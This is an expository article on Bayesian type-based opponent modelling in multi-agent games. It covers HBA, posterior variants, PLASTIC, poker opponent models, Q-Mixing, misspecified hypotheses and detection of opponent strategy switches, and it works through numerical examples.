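An agent that can estimate how likely its opponent is to be friendly can decide whether to trust it, even after the payoffs change. To make this estimate, the agent can start with several complete hypotheses about the opponent, called types, and compare their predictions with what the opponent does. This can work within a few moves, because the agent chooses from a short list instead of learning the opponent's behaviour from scratch. But most of the method's guarantees assume that the list includes the opponent's true type.

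### Games with hidden types

The idea of types goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 proposed a way to analyse games in which players have private information. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) explains that Harsanyi put everything private about a player, including its payoffs and its way of playing, into a single variable called the player's type. Chance assigns the types according to a probability distribution that every player knows, and each player sees only its own type. A player can then use ordinary probability to reason about what the others are like, much as it would reason about their hidden cards in a card game.

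Harsanyi's assumption that players know the distribution in advance was controversial, and it rarely holds for an agent that meets strangers. The stochastic Bayesian game, which two of the three researchers had introduced in 2013, lets the ego agent start without this knowledge. It takes the stochastic game, with its states, actions and transition function T, and adds:

- a set of possible types for each player
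- a payoff function for each player that can depend on its type
- a strategy function π(o | H, θ), the probability that a player of type θ takes action o after the history H of all states and actions so far
- a type distribution Υ, the probability of each combination of types

In each round, the players' types are drawn at random from the distribution Υ, each player learns only its own type, and all players act. The players then receive their rewards and the game moves to its next state, until it reaches one in which the task is complete. Albrecht and colleagues call Υ pure if it puts all its probability on one combination of types, so that every player keeps the same type throughout. If Υ is mixed, a player's type can change from one round to the next.

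A strategy can depend on the whole history, so a type can be a program that learns, retaliates or copies the ego agent, as long as it gives a probability for every action in every situation. The ego agent can use these probabilities to plan for situations in which it has never seen this opponent act.

### From observed moves to a decision

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA, is a general algorithm for playing such a game. It combines Harsanyi's treatment of types with Richard Bellman's equation for long-run value, and "ad hoc" means that the agents have made no arrangements beforehand. The ego agent repeats the last three of these steps every round:

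1. List some hypothetical types and give each a prior probability. The types can come from experts, from a program that generates them from the rules of the game, or from records of past play.
2. Compute each type's likelihood, L(H | θ), which measures how well the type fits the opponent's moves so far. The standard choice is to multiply together the probabilities that the type gave to each of those moves.
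3. Combine the likelihoods with the priors to get the posterior, the probability of each type given the moves.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected long-run payoff under the posterior.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule, where P(θ) is the prior probability of type θ:

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) · P(θ′), summing over all types θ′

Suppose a hostile opponent advances with probability 0.8 in each round and a friendly one with probability 0.3. After three advances, the likelihoods are 0.8³ = 0.512 for the hostile type and 0.3³ = 0.027 for the friendly type. If the two types were equally likely at the start, the probability that the opponent is hostile is now 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or about 95%.

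| Moves observed | Hostile, from a 50% prior | Hostile, from a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| One advance | 73% | 12% |
| Two advances | 88% | 27% |
| Three advances | 95% | 50% |
| Three advances, then a retreat | 84% | 22% |

Each advance multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each retreat multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The prior still matters after three moves. In the trust example from the previous section, guarding is the better choice for a single meeting once the chance of hostility exceeds 26.7%. An agent with the 5% prior therefore trusts the opponent until the second advance, while one with the 50% prior guards from the start.

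Step 4 looks further ahead than a single meeting. With one opponent, the expected payoff of action a is

E(H, a) = Σ Pr(θ | H) · π(o | H, θ) · Q(H, a, o), summing over types θ and opponent actions o

Q(H, a, o) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, o) · [r + γ · max E(H′, a′)], summing over next states s′

Here r is the ego agent's immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and H′ is the history extended by this round. The maximum is over the ego agent's next action a′. Each formula uses the other, so together they describe a tree of possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

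The posterior inside the tree also changes with each imagined move, so the agent can account for what an action would reveal. Suppose it meets the same opponent ten times, the opponent is friendly with probability 0.7, and the agent can learn its type only by trusting it. Trusting once has an expected payoff of 0.5, less than the 1 from guarding. But if the opponent is friendly, the agent can trust it in all ten rounds and earn 50 in total. If it is hostile, the agent loses 10 and then guards for nine rounds, for a total of −1. Trusting in the first round therefore has an expected total payoff of 0.7 · 50 − 0.3 · 1 = 34.7, compared with 10 for guarding throughout.

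This kind of exploration depends on the agent updating its posterior after each imagined round as it plans. *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Albrecht, 2015) gives a version of the algorithm that uses the current posterior for every imagined round. In this example, an agent using that version would expect a payoff of 0.5 from trusting in each round, so it would always guard.

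Searching the full tree takes a lot of computation. If both players have five actions, there are 25 joint actions per round and almost ten million sequences of five rounds, even before counting random outcomes. Practical versions either stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the possible futures.

### Product, sum and correlated posteriors

Multiplying the probabilities of all past moves gives what Albrecht and colleagues call the product posterior. It suits opponents with a fixed type. If the true type is on the list and every type has a positive prior, the agent's predictions of future play eventually become correct.

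An agent can predict its opponent correctly without identifying the opponent's type. In one example, the opponent cooperates as long as the agent does. After any defection by the agent, the opponent may start defecting forever, with probability 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. An agent that never defects predicts the opponent perfectly but learns nothing about how risky a defection would be. Even if it defects and the opponent retaliates permanently, both types remain possible.

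The product posterior can become undefined when the opponent's type changes. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the opponent's type is drawn at random each round. Once the opponent has played both actions, each type assigns probability zero to one of them, so both likelihoods are zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them, so a single move that is impossible under a type does not eliminate that type. In the A-or-B example, each type's total grows in proportion to how often that type is randomly selected, so the posterior converges to the true distribution.

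But adding is a poor way to identify a fixed type that acts at random. If the opponent always plays A and the alternative type plays A or B with equal probability, the first type's total grows by 1 each round and the second's by 0.5, so the posterior for the true type stays at two thirds however long they play. With the hostile and friendly types from the worked example, the sum posterior for a hostile opponent settles at about 64%, while the product posterior approaches 100%.

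Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior learns any pure or mixed distribution, provided that types are independent across players and that average overlap and average stochasticity both fall to zero over time. Overlap measures how far several types could have produced the same moves, and stochasticity measures how randomly the types act. An opponent that experiments early and then acts predictably can meet the stochasticity requirement. To reduce overlap, the researchers advise designers to avoid lists of very similar types, which also waste computation.

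With several opponents, the types may depend on each other. Suppose two opponents are each type A half the time and type B half the time, but never the same type. The sum posterior treats their types as independent, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%, although two of them never occur. The correlated posterior keeps a total for every combination and learns the true distribution, under the same two conditions as the sum posterior. This takes more memory. With ten types for each of three opponents, the sum posterior keeps 30 totals and the correlated posterior keeps 1,000.

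Albrecht tested a variant of the sum posterior on 427 visitors to a science exhibition in London. The variant gave more weight to recent moves and ignored moves more than six rounds old, to keep up with people who changed strategy. Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against an algorithm that predicted their next move from the frequencies of their past moves. HBA used five hand-written types for the prisoner's dilemma and six for rock-paper-scissors.

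The two algorithms earned about the same average payoff in both games. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA won 53.7% of its games, and the other algorithm won 44.0%. In over 28% of the prisoner's dilemma games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the other algorithm. HBA therefore matched a strong alternative using only a few crude types. Albrecht acknowledges, however, that the trial did not always follow the usual protocols for experiments with people.

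### The Kalai-Lehrer condition

The guarantee for the product posterior comes from a 1993 result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Their condition, absolute continuity, requires an agent's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality. If the condition holds, then for any small error ε there is a time after which

(1 − ε) · believed probability ≤ true probability ≤ (1 + ε) · believed probability

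for every continuation of the game that can really occur.

A list that contains the true type meets this condition automatically. The agent's probability for any event is an average over its types, so it is at least the prior of the true type times the event's true probability. If the true type has a prior of 1%, the agent gives at least a 0.5% chance to any event whose true probability is 50%. As the agent observes more play, the types that predict worse lose their weight.

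A reasonable belief can violate this condition, because an "event" can cover an infinite sequence of play. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gives an example in which an opponent chooses action 1 with a fixed probability δ, and the agent spreads its belief smoothly over all values of δ between 0 and 1. The long-run frequency of action 1 is certain to equal δ, but the agent gives that exact frequency zero probability because its belief is spread over a continuous range.

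This failure does little harm in practice because the agent's estimate can still approach the true δ. Albrecht and Stone note that other researchers consider the condition too strong for practical use, since it guarantees accurate predictions about the infinite future.

A more serious limitation is that the result covers how accurately an agent predicts its opponent's behavior, but not the payoff the agent receives. For example, an agent can correctly predict that an opponent it has provoked will keep punishing it. Albrecht and colleagues also cite work showing that, in some games, players who hold beliefs about each other cannot predict correctly while also playing optimally given those beliefs.

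### Why the prior can matter after the agent knows the type

If an agent identifies the opponent after a few moves, its prior over opponent types should make little difference in the long run. Albrecht and colleagues tested this on 78 two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. HBA received ten possible types for the opponent, one of them correct. Games lasted 100 rounds against randomly generated types and 10,000 rounds against opponents that tried to learn HBA's behaviour.

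HBA often identified the opponent's true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20. Even so, the choice of prior often had a statistically significant effect on long-run payoffs. The researchers explain that different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponent then adapted to those moves. By the time HBA identified the type, the two players might have settled into a worse pattern of play.

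An agent that plans far enough ahead can see that its opening moves were poor and steer the game to a better pattern, so its prior over opponent types matters less. But a moderate increase in planning depth sometimes made the prior matter more. An agent that plans only a move or two ahead may see no difference between the types, and so open the same way under any prior. One that looks slightly further sees a difference and acts on its prior, but doesn't look far enough ahead to undo a bad start. A designer without enough computing power for deep planning therefore can't assume that a little more depth will help.

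The experiment compared ten ways of computing a prior from the types themselves. One of them, the utility prior, favours types against which HBA could earn a lot. It weights each type in proportion to the tenth power of HBA's best possible payoff against it over five rounds, so a type worth 20 points gets almost 18 times the weight of one worth 15. This prior gave HBA higher payoffs than an equal prior across a wide range of the games, even though HBA's potential earnings are no evidence of the opponent's type. A prior favouring types that could earn a lot for themselves produced higher payoffs for the opponent and fairer outcomes.

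Favouring a random half of the types had no such consistent effect, so the benefit did not come merely from concentrating on fewer types. The researchers suggest that an optimistic prior commits HBA to opening moves that would lead to a good outcome if the optimism were justified, and that HBA quickly corrects its beliefs if it is not. Mistakes did fairly little harm in these small games, where the true type was always on the list. They do more harm in the trust example, where a single mistake loses 10 points.

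### PLASTIC and teams without prior coordination

In a team of strangers, an agent can assume everyone shares its goal, but it still has to work out how they pursue it. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues developed an algorithm for such teams called PLASTIC, which comes in two versions. Both reuse what the agent learned from earlier teammates.

PLASTIC-Model learns a model of each type of past teammate. In the pursuit game, where four predators try to surround a prey on a grid, it observes each type for 50,000 steps and trains a decision tree to predict that type's moves. When it joins a new team, it updates the probability that each model describes its teammates and uses these probabilities to plan its own moves.

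New teammates rarely match an old model exactly, and under Bayes' rule a single wrong prediction can eliminate a model that is otherwise good. PLASTIC therefore uses a gentler update:

new weight = old weight · (1 − η · loss), where loss = 1 − the probability the model gave to the observed move

The agent then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The constant η is at most 0.5, so no single move can cut a model's weight by more than half before rescaling. In the worked example, this rule with η = 0.5 gives a 73% chance that the opponent is hostile after three advances, instead of 95%. The rule learns more slowly but tolerates errors in the models. In informal tests, Barrett and colleagues found it did better than Bayes' rule with unfamiliar teammates.

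PLASTIC-Model plans by sampling possible futures, picking a model for each at random according to the current probabilities. On a 5-by-5 grid with teammates whose behaviour it knew, this method took under ten seconds per episode and averaged 91.7 captures. An exact calculation, which had to run only once, took 12 hours and averaged 92.8. An agent that copied its teammates averaged 67.8, so knowing how others behave is most useful when it lets the agent act differently from them.

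A 20-by-20 grid has about 10¹³ states, and simulated robot soccer is even harder because positions are continuous. For such games, PLASTIC-Policy learns a complete policy for playing with each past team, then uses the policy for the past team most similar to the current one. To measure similarity, it finds each past team's recorded situation closest to the current team's and compares what happened next in both cases. The agent does not have to plan during play, but it needs a separate policy for every team, whereas PLASTIC-Model can describe a new mixture of familiar teammates with the models it already has.

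### Estimating settings within a type

Many behaviours depend on continuous settings, such as how far a robot can see. Defining a separate type for each combination of values quickly becomes impractical, since ten values for each of three settings require 1,000 versions of every type. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes two alternatives. The agent can hold a belief over the continuous values, or it can keep a short list of types and estimate the settings within each one.

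Albrecht and Stone took the second approach in a game where agents of different skill levels collect items on a grid, and some items need several agents to lift them. Two of the four agent types chose their own targets, and the other two followed other agents. Each type had three unknown settings: skill level, range of sight and angle of view.

With the wrong settings, the ego agent's team finished the task much less often, even though the true type was among the candidates. On a 10-by-10 grid, the team finished in 98% of games with the correct settings for the true type and 71% with random settings. On a larger grid with three agents, the rate fell from 79% to 41%. Some agents with random settings repeated the same useless actions forever because their predictions never revealed the problem.

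By the end of a game on the smaller grid, agents with random settings gave the true type an average probability of only 31%, up from 25% at the start. Yet they typically gave over 90% to a single type. A confident posterior is therefore weak evidence that the agent has found the right type, because its probabilities are only relative to the hypotheses as the agent has specified them.

Estimating the settings during play improved completion rates substantially. The method that completed the most games searched for the settings that best fit the whole history, and took about one second to update one type. A faster method kept an approximate probability curve for each setting and took 0.05 seconds. Its estimates of individual settings were more accurate on average, but it completed fewer games because it found the right combination less often. Updating only one well-chosen type per move did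 about as well as updating all four, with roughly a quarter of the computation.

### Poker and hidden cards

These methods assume that the ego agent sees everything relevant to the opponent's choices. In poker, the agent usually doesn't see the opponent's cards. If someone bets heavily and everyone else folds, the bet may have been a bluff or backed by a strong hand.

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) handles hidden cards by averaging over the hands the opponent could hold. When both players show their cards, the likelihood of a strategy is the product of the probabilities it gives to the opponent's actions with the hand shown. When someone folds, the agent sums this product over every possible hand.

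An agent can learn less about its opponent's type from a bet when the opponent's card stays hidden. In a small game from *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), the opponent holds a king or a jack with equal probability and bets $10 or $1, while the agent always holds a queen. Suppose every opponent bets $10 with a king, but a cautious type does so with a jack 10% of the time and a bluffer 70% of the time. If the card stays hidden, a $10 bet has probability 0.55 from the cautious type and 0.85 from the bluffer, so seeing one multiplies the odds of a bluffer by about 1.5. If the agent sees that the card was a jack, the same bet multiplies the odds by seven.

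Southey and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to use its posterior over opponent strategies: play the best response to the whole posterior, to the single most likely strategy, or to one strategy drawn at random from the posterior. Responding only to the most likely strategy can earn much less than responding to the whole posterior. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent is rock-heavy with probability 51% and scissors-heavy with probability 49%. Paper is the best response to the likelier type, but it earns only 0.005 a round on average. Rock, the best response to the whole posterior, earns about 0.12.

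In tests on Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards, this difference hardly mattered. The agent drew 1,000 possible strategies before play and updated their probabilities after each hand. Against an equilibrium player, one strategy had most of the posterior probability in under 20 hands, so the three responses became nearly the same. Over 200 hands against opponents drawn from its own prior, the agent won more than either an equilibrium player or a program that learned from the frequencies of past actions. Southey and colleagues warn that drawing opponents from the agent's own prior is the best possible case for a Bayesian agent.

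They also found that the frequency-based program could come to predict that its opponent always had a winning hand and start folding, after which it never saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake. A prior protects against this because a few strong hands aren't enough to rule out ordinary opponents.

Updating the posterior over 1,000 sampled strategies takes little computation even in full Texas hold'em, because the work per hand grows only with the number of samples. But the game has around 10¹⁸ states, so calculating the best response to the whole posterior is impractical. Southey and colleagues therefore used the response to a randomly drawn strategy. This approach did about as well as the frequency-based program, with a small advantage late in the 200 hands.

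### Opponents that reason about the agent

An opponent may also have beliefs about the ego agent, including about what the ego agent believes. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) represents these nested beliefs by allowing an opponent's type to include its beliefs about the state and the ego agent. "Partially observable" means that agents receive incomplete or noisy signals about the state and each other's actions. Designers limit the nesting of beliefs to a fixed depth.

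This helps in cases like Alice and Bob's in the previous section, where a refusal to cooperate could come from selfishness or from distrust. If the cause is distrust, a generous move might change the opponent's mind, and an I-POMDP agent can work out whether the move is worth the risk.

But the number of possibilities grows quickly with depth. With ten models of the other agent at each level, three levels give 1,000 chains of belief, and the agent must also track every possible hidden state. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, say that the solutions are infeasible to compute in many cases. HBA avoids much of this computation by assuming that all agents see the state and each other's actions, and by treating each type as a program whose inner workings it doesn't need to examine. A type can still reason about the ego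 agent, but that type must be written or learned beforehand.

### Q-Mixing

Planning through a tree of futures is too slow for many games, so an agent can instead learn its responses in advance and use the posterior only to combine them. In Q-Mixing, a method by Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, the agent trains separately against each opponent in a set. From each opponent θ it learns Q(s, a | θ), the long-run return from taking action a in situation s and then playing as well as possible against that opponent. During play, a classifier estimates the probability of each opponent from what the agent currently sees, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted average:

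Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(θ | s) · Q(s, a | θ), summing over opponents θ

If the mix of opponents changes after training, the agent only has to change the weight it gives each opponent type. For a single round of rock-paper-scissors, this reweighting gives an exact result. If the opponent is equally likely to favor rock or scissors, the agent plays rock, the best fixed choice against that mix.

Over several rounds, the formula is only an approximation because it doesn't account for what the agent might learn later. In the ten-round trust example, each learned value is calculated as if the agent will respond correctly to that opponent from the second round on, whether or not it has identified the opponent. The weighted value of trusting first is 34.7 and that of guarding first is 0.7 · 46 + 0.3 · 10 = 35.2, so the agent guards. Since guarding reveals nothing about the opponent, the agent faces the same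 comparison in every round and ends up with 10 points. Smith and colleagues describe a corrected version that accounts for how the agent's beliefs will change, but it requires an accurate model of the game with every opponent and may be infeasible.

Despite this flaw, Q-Mixing did well in a game where two players compete for apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. Even with fixed weights, it scored higher against an equal mix of three opponents than an agent trained directly on that mix. Training against one opponent at a time produced more specialised play. Against one of the three, the specialist averaged 228, while the agent trained on the mix averaged 208. Adding the classifier raised scores across different mixes of the three opponents but also made them more variable, because the agent sometimes misidentified its opponent and chose the wrong response.

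The agent needs a separately trained response to each opponent and has to evaluate every response at each move, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of opponents. Smith and colleagues reduced both by training one small network to imitate the weighted combination of responses. In the apple game, it matched the fixed-weight version's score, with slightly more variation between runs.

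## What happens when the opponent fits none of the hypotheses, or changes?

Most guarantees in the previous section assume that the opponent's true type is on the agent's list. A deployed agent may well meet an opponent that isn't on the list, or one that changes during play. Bayes' rule usually still produces a posterior in these cases, and it can look just as certain as a correct one.

### Confident and wrong

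Suppose the agent considers two initially equally likely types of opponent, one that cooperates with probability 0.9 in each round and one with probability 0.2. The real opponent cooperates with probability 0.6. Each cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 type by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each defection divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence determines which type wins in the long run. It measures how badly a type's probabilities q predict an opponent whose true probabilities are p:

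D(p, q) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)), summing over actions a

The divergence is about 0.311 for the 0.9 type and 0.382 for the 0.2 type (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). The log odds in favour of the 0.9 type therefore grow by 0.071 a round on average. After 100 rounds their expected value is about 7, equivalent to odds of over 1,000 to 1. Given enough rounds, the agent becomes certain of the 0.9 type because it is the less wrong of the two.

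Meanwhile, the agent's forecasts get worse. Before the first round, its equal weights give a 55% chance of cooperation, close to the true 60%. After 100 rounds, with odds of 1,000 to 1, its forecast is almost 90%. With the payoffs from the earlier trust example (5 or −10 for trusting, 1 for guarding), the agent should guard, and with its original forecast it would. Instead it now trusts the opponent because it expects about 3.5 points a round, when trusting actually yields an average of −1.

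The agent's conclusion also depends heavily on chance. If the opponent happens to cooperate 55 times in 100 instead of 60, the odds are about 50,000 to 1 in favour of the 0.2 type. Unless it cooperates exactly 58 times, the agent ends up at least 97% sure of one type or the other. Two copies of the agent could therefore meet the same opponent and each become nearly certain of a different type.

The sum posterior, which adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, would settle at about 57% for the 0.9 type and forecast cooperation 60% of the time. This forecast is so accurate only by coincidence, but slower updating does limit the damage.

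*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a similar problem with live opponents in economic games. One offer moved the agent's estimate of an opponent's discount factor, how much it values later payoffs, from 0.819 to 0.92. The opponents that caused such jumps were erratic or reversed their trends, so they gave little evidence of any fixed type. The developers changed the update to pull the new weights part of the way back towards the old ones. Against an opponent whose true discount factor was not among the listed values, this cut the average error from 0.053 to 0.023.

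### When no type allows the observed move

Sometimes an opponent makes a move that has zero probability under every remaining type. For example, if the only types are "always A" and "always B", an opponent that alternates between A and B soon eliminates both. The posterior is then undefined, as it was in the previous section's example of a type that changed at random, and the agent has no beliefs about the opponent to use in planning.

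A simple repair is to assume that every type occasionally acts at random, so that "always A" plays B 1% of the time. After an A and then a B, the odds between the two types are even again, and the agent can continue. But the repair also hides a useful warning. If the opponent makes a move to which every type gives zero probability, the list of types is certainly incomplete, so a designer should record the event before smoothing the probabilities. The 0.9 and 0.2 types never trigger this warning, because both allow both actions.

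### Wrong types that do no harm

A wrong list of types matters only if it leads the agent to act badly. Albrecht and colleagues worked out when an agent can still complete its task with wrong types. They compared two versions of HBA, the type-based algorithm from the previous section, against the same real opponent. The ideal version always has access to the opponent's current and future types, while the actual version has only its list and its posterior over that list. The agent receives 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

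In one of their examples, the agent must choose the same action as an opponent that alternates left, right, left, right. The agent considers two types of opponent, one that always plays right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts only about half of the opponent's moves, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent completes the task by that round. If the agent considered only a type that repeats right, left, it would choose the wrong action in every round and never complete the task, while always expecting to succeed.

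Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap the agent in this way. A designer can avoid permanent traps by including a model that learns from the opponent's moves and is guaranteed to become accurate. For lists that are not critical, they prove guarantees of increasing strength:

| If the ideal agent... | ...so does the actual agent, provided that |
|---|---|
| has some chance of finishing | it picks only actions after which the ideal agent could still finish |
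| is certain to finish | it enters only states that the ideal agent might enter |
| finishes with at least probability p | it picks only actions that the ideal agent might pick |
| finishes within t rounds with at least probability p | the two processes are bisimilar |

(The third guarantee is exact only if the agent doesn't discount later rewards.)

Two processes are bisimilar if the states of the game can be sorted into groups that meet two conditions. Finished states are grouped only with finished states, and from any two states in the same group, both processes have the same probability of moving to each group. For example, suppose a cook wrongly predicts its partner's route and so takes the left-hand path to the pot instead of an equally long right-hand one. If the soup is just as likely to be ready at each later time, corresponding states on the two paths can be grouped together, and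 the mistake makes no difference.

Existing software can check this condition efficiently, but it needs the opponent's true types. A designer can therefore check before deployment whether a short list is good enough for opponents they can describe, but not for opponents nobody thought of. The check also covers only finishing the task, not maximising payoffs in general.

### Why a broader list may not be enough

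Broadening the list of hypotheses to include every plausible opponent can fail when the opponent is also learning. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many infinitely repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs who play optimally will each choose a strategy that the other had ruled out.

A more general version is in Nachbar (2003), *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. It shows that, in a large class of games, no beliefs can meet three conditions at once:

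- Whenever both players use strategies that the other considers possible, their forecasts become accurate.
- The strategies they consider possible are sufficiently varied.
- Each player has a best response among the strategies that the other considers possible.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. If they were right, both would learn to forecast accurately. But the best response to this belief is to change one's own play as the estimate changes, so neither player uses a fixed probability.

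The proof uses the fact that every strategy in these games has what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", an opposing strategy that would make a player regret the original one after learning to predict the opponent. If the matching player follows a fixed sequence of heads and tails, its evil twin always shows the opposite side. A sufficiently varied list includes such twins, so no strategy on it can remain optimal against every strategy the player is supposed to be able to learn to predict.

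Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that this requirement is too strong, because players need to learn only how optimising opponents would play. In a game where both players score only by making different choices, an "evil twin" that always makes the same choice as the player also hurts itself, so the player can reasonably ignore it. Norman shows that Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in many coordination games. The conflict remains in matching pennies when players care little about the future, because there the evil twin gains from its behaviour.

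Another possible solution is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the opponent's behaviour, such as what it does in even-numbered rounds. *fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with such partial models.

### Testing a hypothesis during play

In the 0.9/0.2 example, counting how often the opponent cooperated would have exposed the error. An opponent of the 0.9 type cooperates about 90 times in 100, with a standard deviation of 3, and one of the 0.2 type about 20 times, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed 60 is ten standard deviations from both. The posterior does not reveal this because it only compares the types with each other.

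Counting works here because the predicted probabilities never change. A type usually reacts to the history of play, so its predictions differ from round to round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, give this example with three actions:

| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Observed action | Its probability divided by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
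| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

Every observed action was possible, so the agent can't reject the hypothesis outright. But the last column averages 0.47, and its expected average if the hypothesis is correct is 0.81. To judge whether that gap is too large to be chance, the agent needs to know how much such scores normally vary. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test estimates this during play:

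1. In each round, draw an action from the hypothesised behaviour. This builds up an artificial record alongside the real one.
2. Score both records against the predictions and average the difference over time.
3. Draw more artificial records, usually 50, and calculate the same difference for each. These show how large the difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true.
4. Fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to these differences. Divide its height at the real difference by its height at the peak to get an approximate p-value, and reject the hypothesis if this is below 0.01.

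The curve needs to be able to lean because the differences can be lopsided early on, although they eventually follow an ordinary bell curve.

The test can combine three scores. The first is the ratio in the table. The second compares the hypothesis's probability for the observed action with its probabilities for actions drawn from the hypothesis. The third measures the overlap between how often the opponent took each action and the average probability the hypothesis gave that action.

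In the first experiment, each opponent followed a random sequence of action probabilities and ignored what the agent did. There were 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, and the hypothesis was correct in half of them. The test's accuracy was often close to 100%, even with 20 actions. The overlap score alone rarely detected a wrong hypothesis, because all these opponents used every action about equally often in the long run. A test cycle took under 10 milliseconds, even when it included refitting the curve.

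The test did worse on opponents that react to the agent. It still usually accepted correct hypotheses, but it had mixed success rejecting wrong ones because it uses only the situations that the agent's own actions produce. If an opponent would retaliate against a defection but the agent never defects, the test can't detect that a hypothesis leaves out the retaliation.

Making the agent act at random exposed more of the opponents' behaviour and improved accuracy considerably, especially when the opponents were decision trees. Accuracy stayed relatively low for neural-network opponents, partly because some of the wrong hypotheses had almost the same action probabilities as the real opponent. Mistaking one of these hypotheses for the real opponent would often have little effect on the agent's decisions.

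Random actions are an inefficient way to gather evidence. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that instead steers the interaction towards the states where a person's behaviour reveals most about their goal.

After a rejection, the agent also doesn't know what to believe instead. It can fall back on safe play or build a new model. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) gives two ways to build one. The first method fits a blend of known strategies. A blend of four parts of the 0.9 type and three parts of the 0.2 type cooperates 60% of the time, so this method could describe the opponent that produced the misleading posterior. But no blend of the two types cooperates 95% of the time. For such cases, the second method reconstructs a whole strategy without a library of known ones.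 With enough exploration, its predictions eventually match everything the agent can observe. Both methods assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

### Reusing old responses when the opponent changes

Even an agent with a complete list can be slow to notice that the opponent has changed, because old evidence still counts. Bayesian policy reuse illustrates the problem. It is a method for choosing among stored policies, and Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, explain how researchers adapted it from single-agent tasks to opponents. The agent keeps a library of policies and, for each one, a record of the returns it tends to get against each known opponent strategy. It then repeats three steps:

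1. Choose a policy using the current probabilities of the opponent's strategies. The recommended rule favours policies with a good chance of beating the best return the agent currently expects.
2. Play an episode and observe the return.
3. Update the probability of each strategy by Bayes' rule, using how likely that return was against it.

The agent can update its beliefs about the opponent's strategy from game results alone, without observing the opponent's actions. Suppose one of the agent's policies wins 80% of games against strategy A and 30% against strategy B. If A and B are equally likely at first, a single loss lowers the probability of A from 50% to 22%.

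Suppose the opponent plays A for 20 games and the agent wins 16 of them. The odds are then over 40,000 to 1 in favour of A. If the opponent switches to B and the agent keeps using the same policy, it takes about 18 more games on average before the odds are even again.

Several extensions deal with changing opponents. BPR+ starts without any models and learns a response to the first opponent strategy it meets. When performance drops, it stores that response in case the strategy returns. This is an advantage over an earlier method, MDP-CL. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that MDP-CL compares models of the opponent over time and relearns from scratch when they differ too much. BPR+ works only in repeated games with a single state. Bayes-Pepper handles stochastic games but not unknown strategies. Deep BPR+ adds neural networks.

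To detect an unknown strategy, Yang and colleagues track the agent's win rate over a fixed number of recent games. If it falls below a threshold, they conclude that no stored policy works and train a new one. Using more games makes the decision more accurate but delays it. Suppose the agent wins 70% of games against known strategies and 40% against a new one, with the threshold at 55%. If the win rate covers the last ten games, it falls below the threshold about five games after the change, but it also has a 15% chance of being below the threshold when nothing has changed. With 100 games, that chance is under 0.1%, but detection takes about 50 games. The opponent must then keep its new strategy while the agent learns a response, or the learning may never converge.

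### Detecting a switch from prediction errors

Win rates are a slow signal because a whole game gives only one result. The opponent's actions provide evidence at every step. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use this evidence in a method called OPS-DeMo. It keeps a running error for each known opponent policy and updates it after every move:

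new error = old error + (1 − probability the policy gave to the observed action) − decay

The error can't go below zero or above a threshold. If the error reaches the threshold for the policy the agent thinks its opponent is using, the agent concludes that the opponent has switched. It then assumes the opponent is using the policy with the lowest error, and halves that error so that it doesn't immediately change its assumption again.

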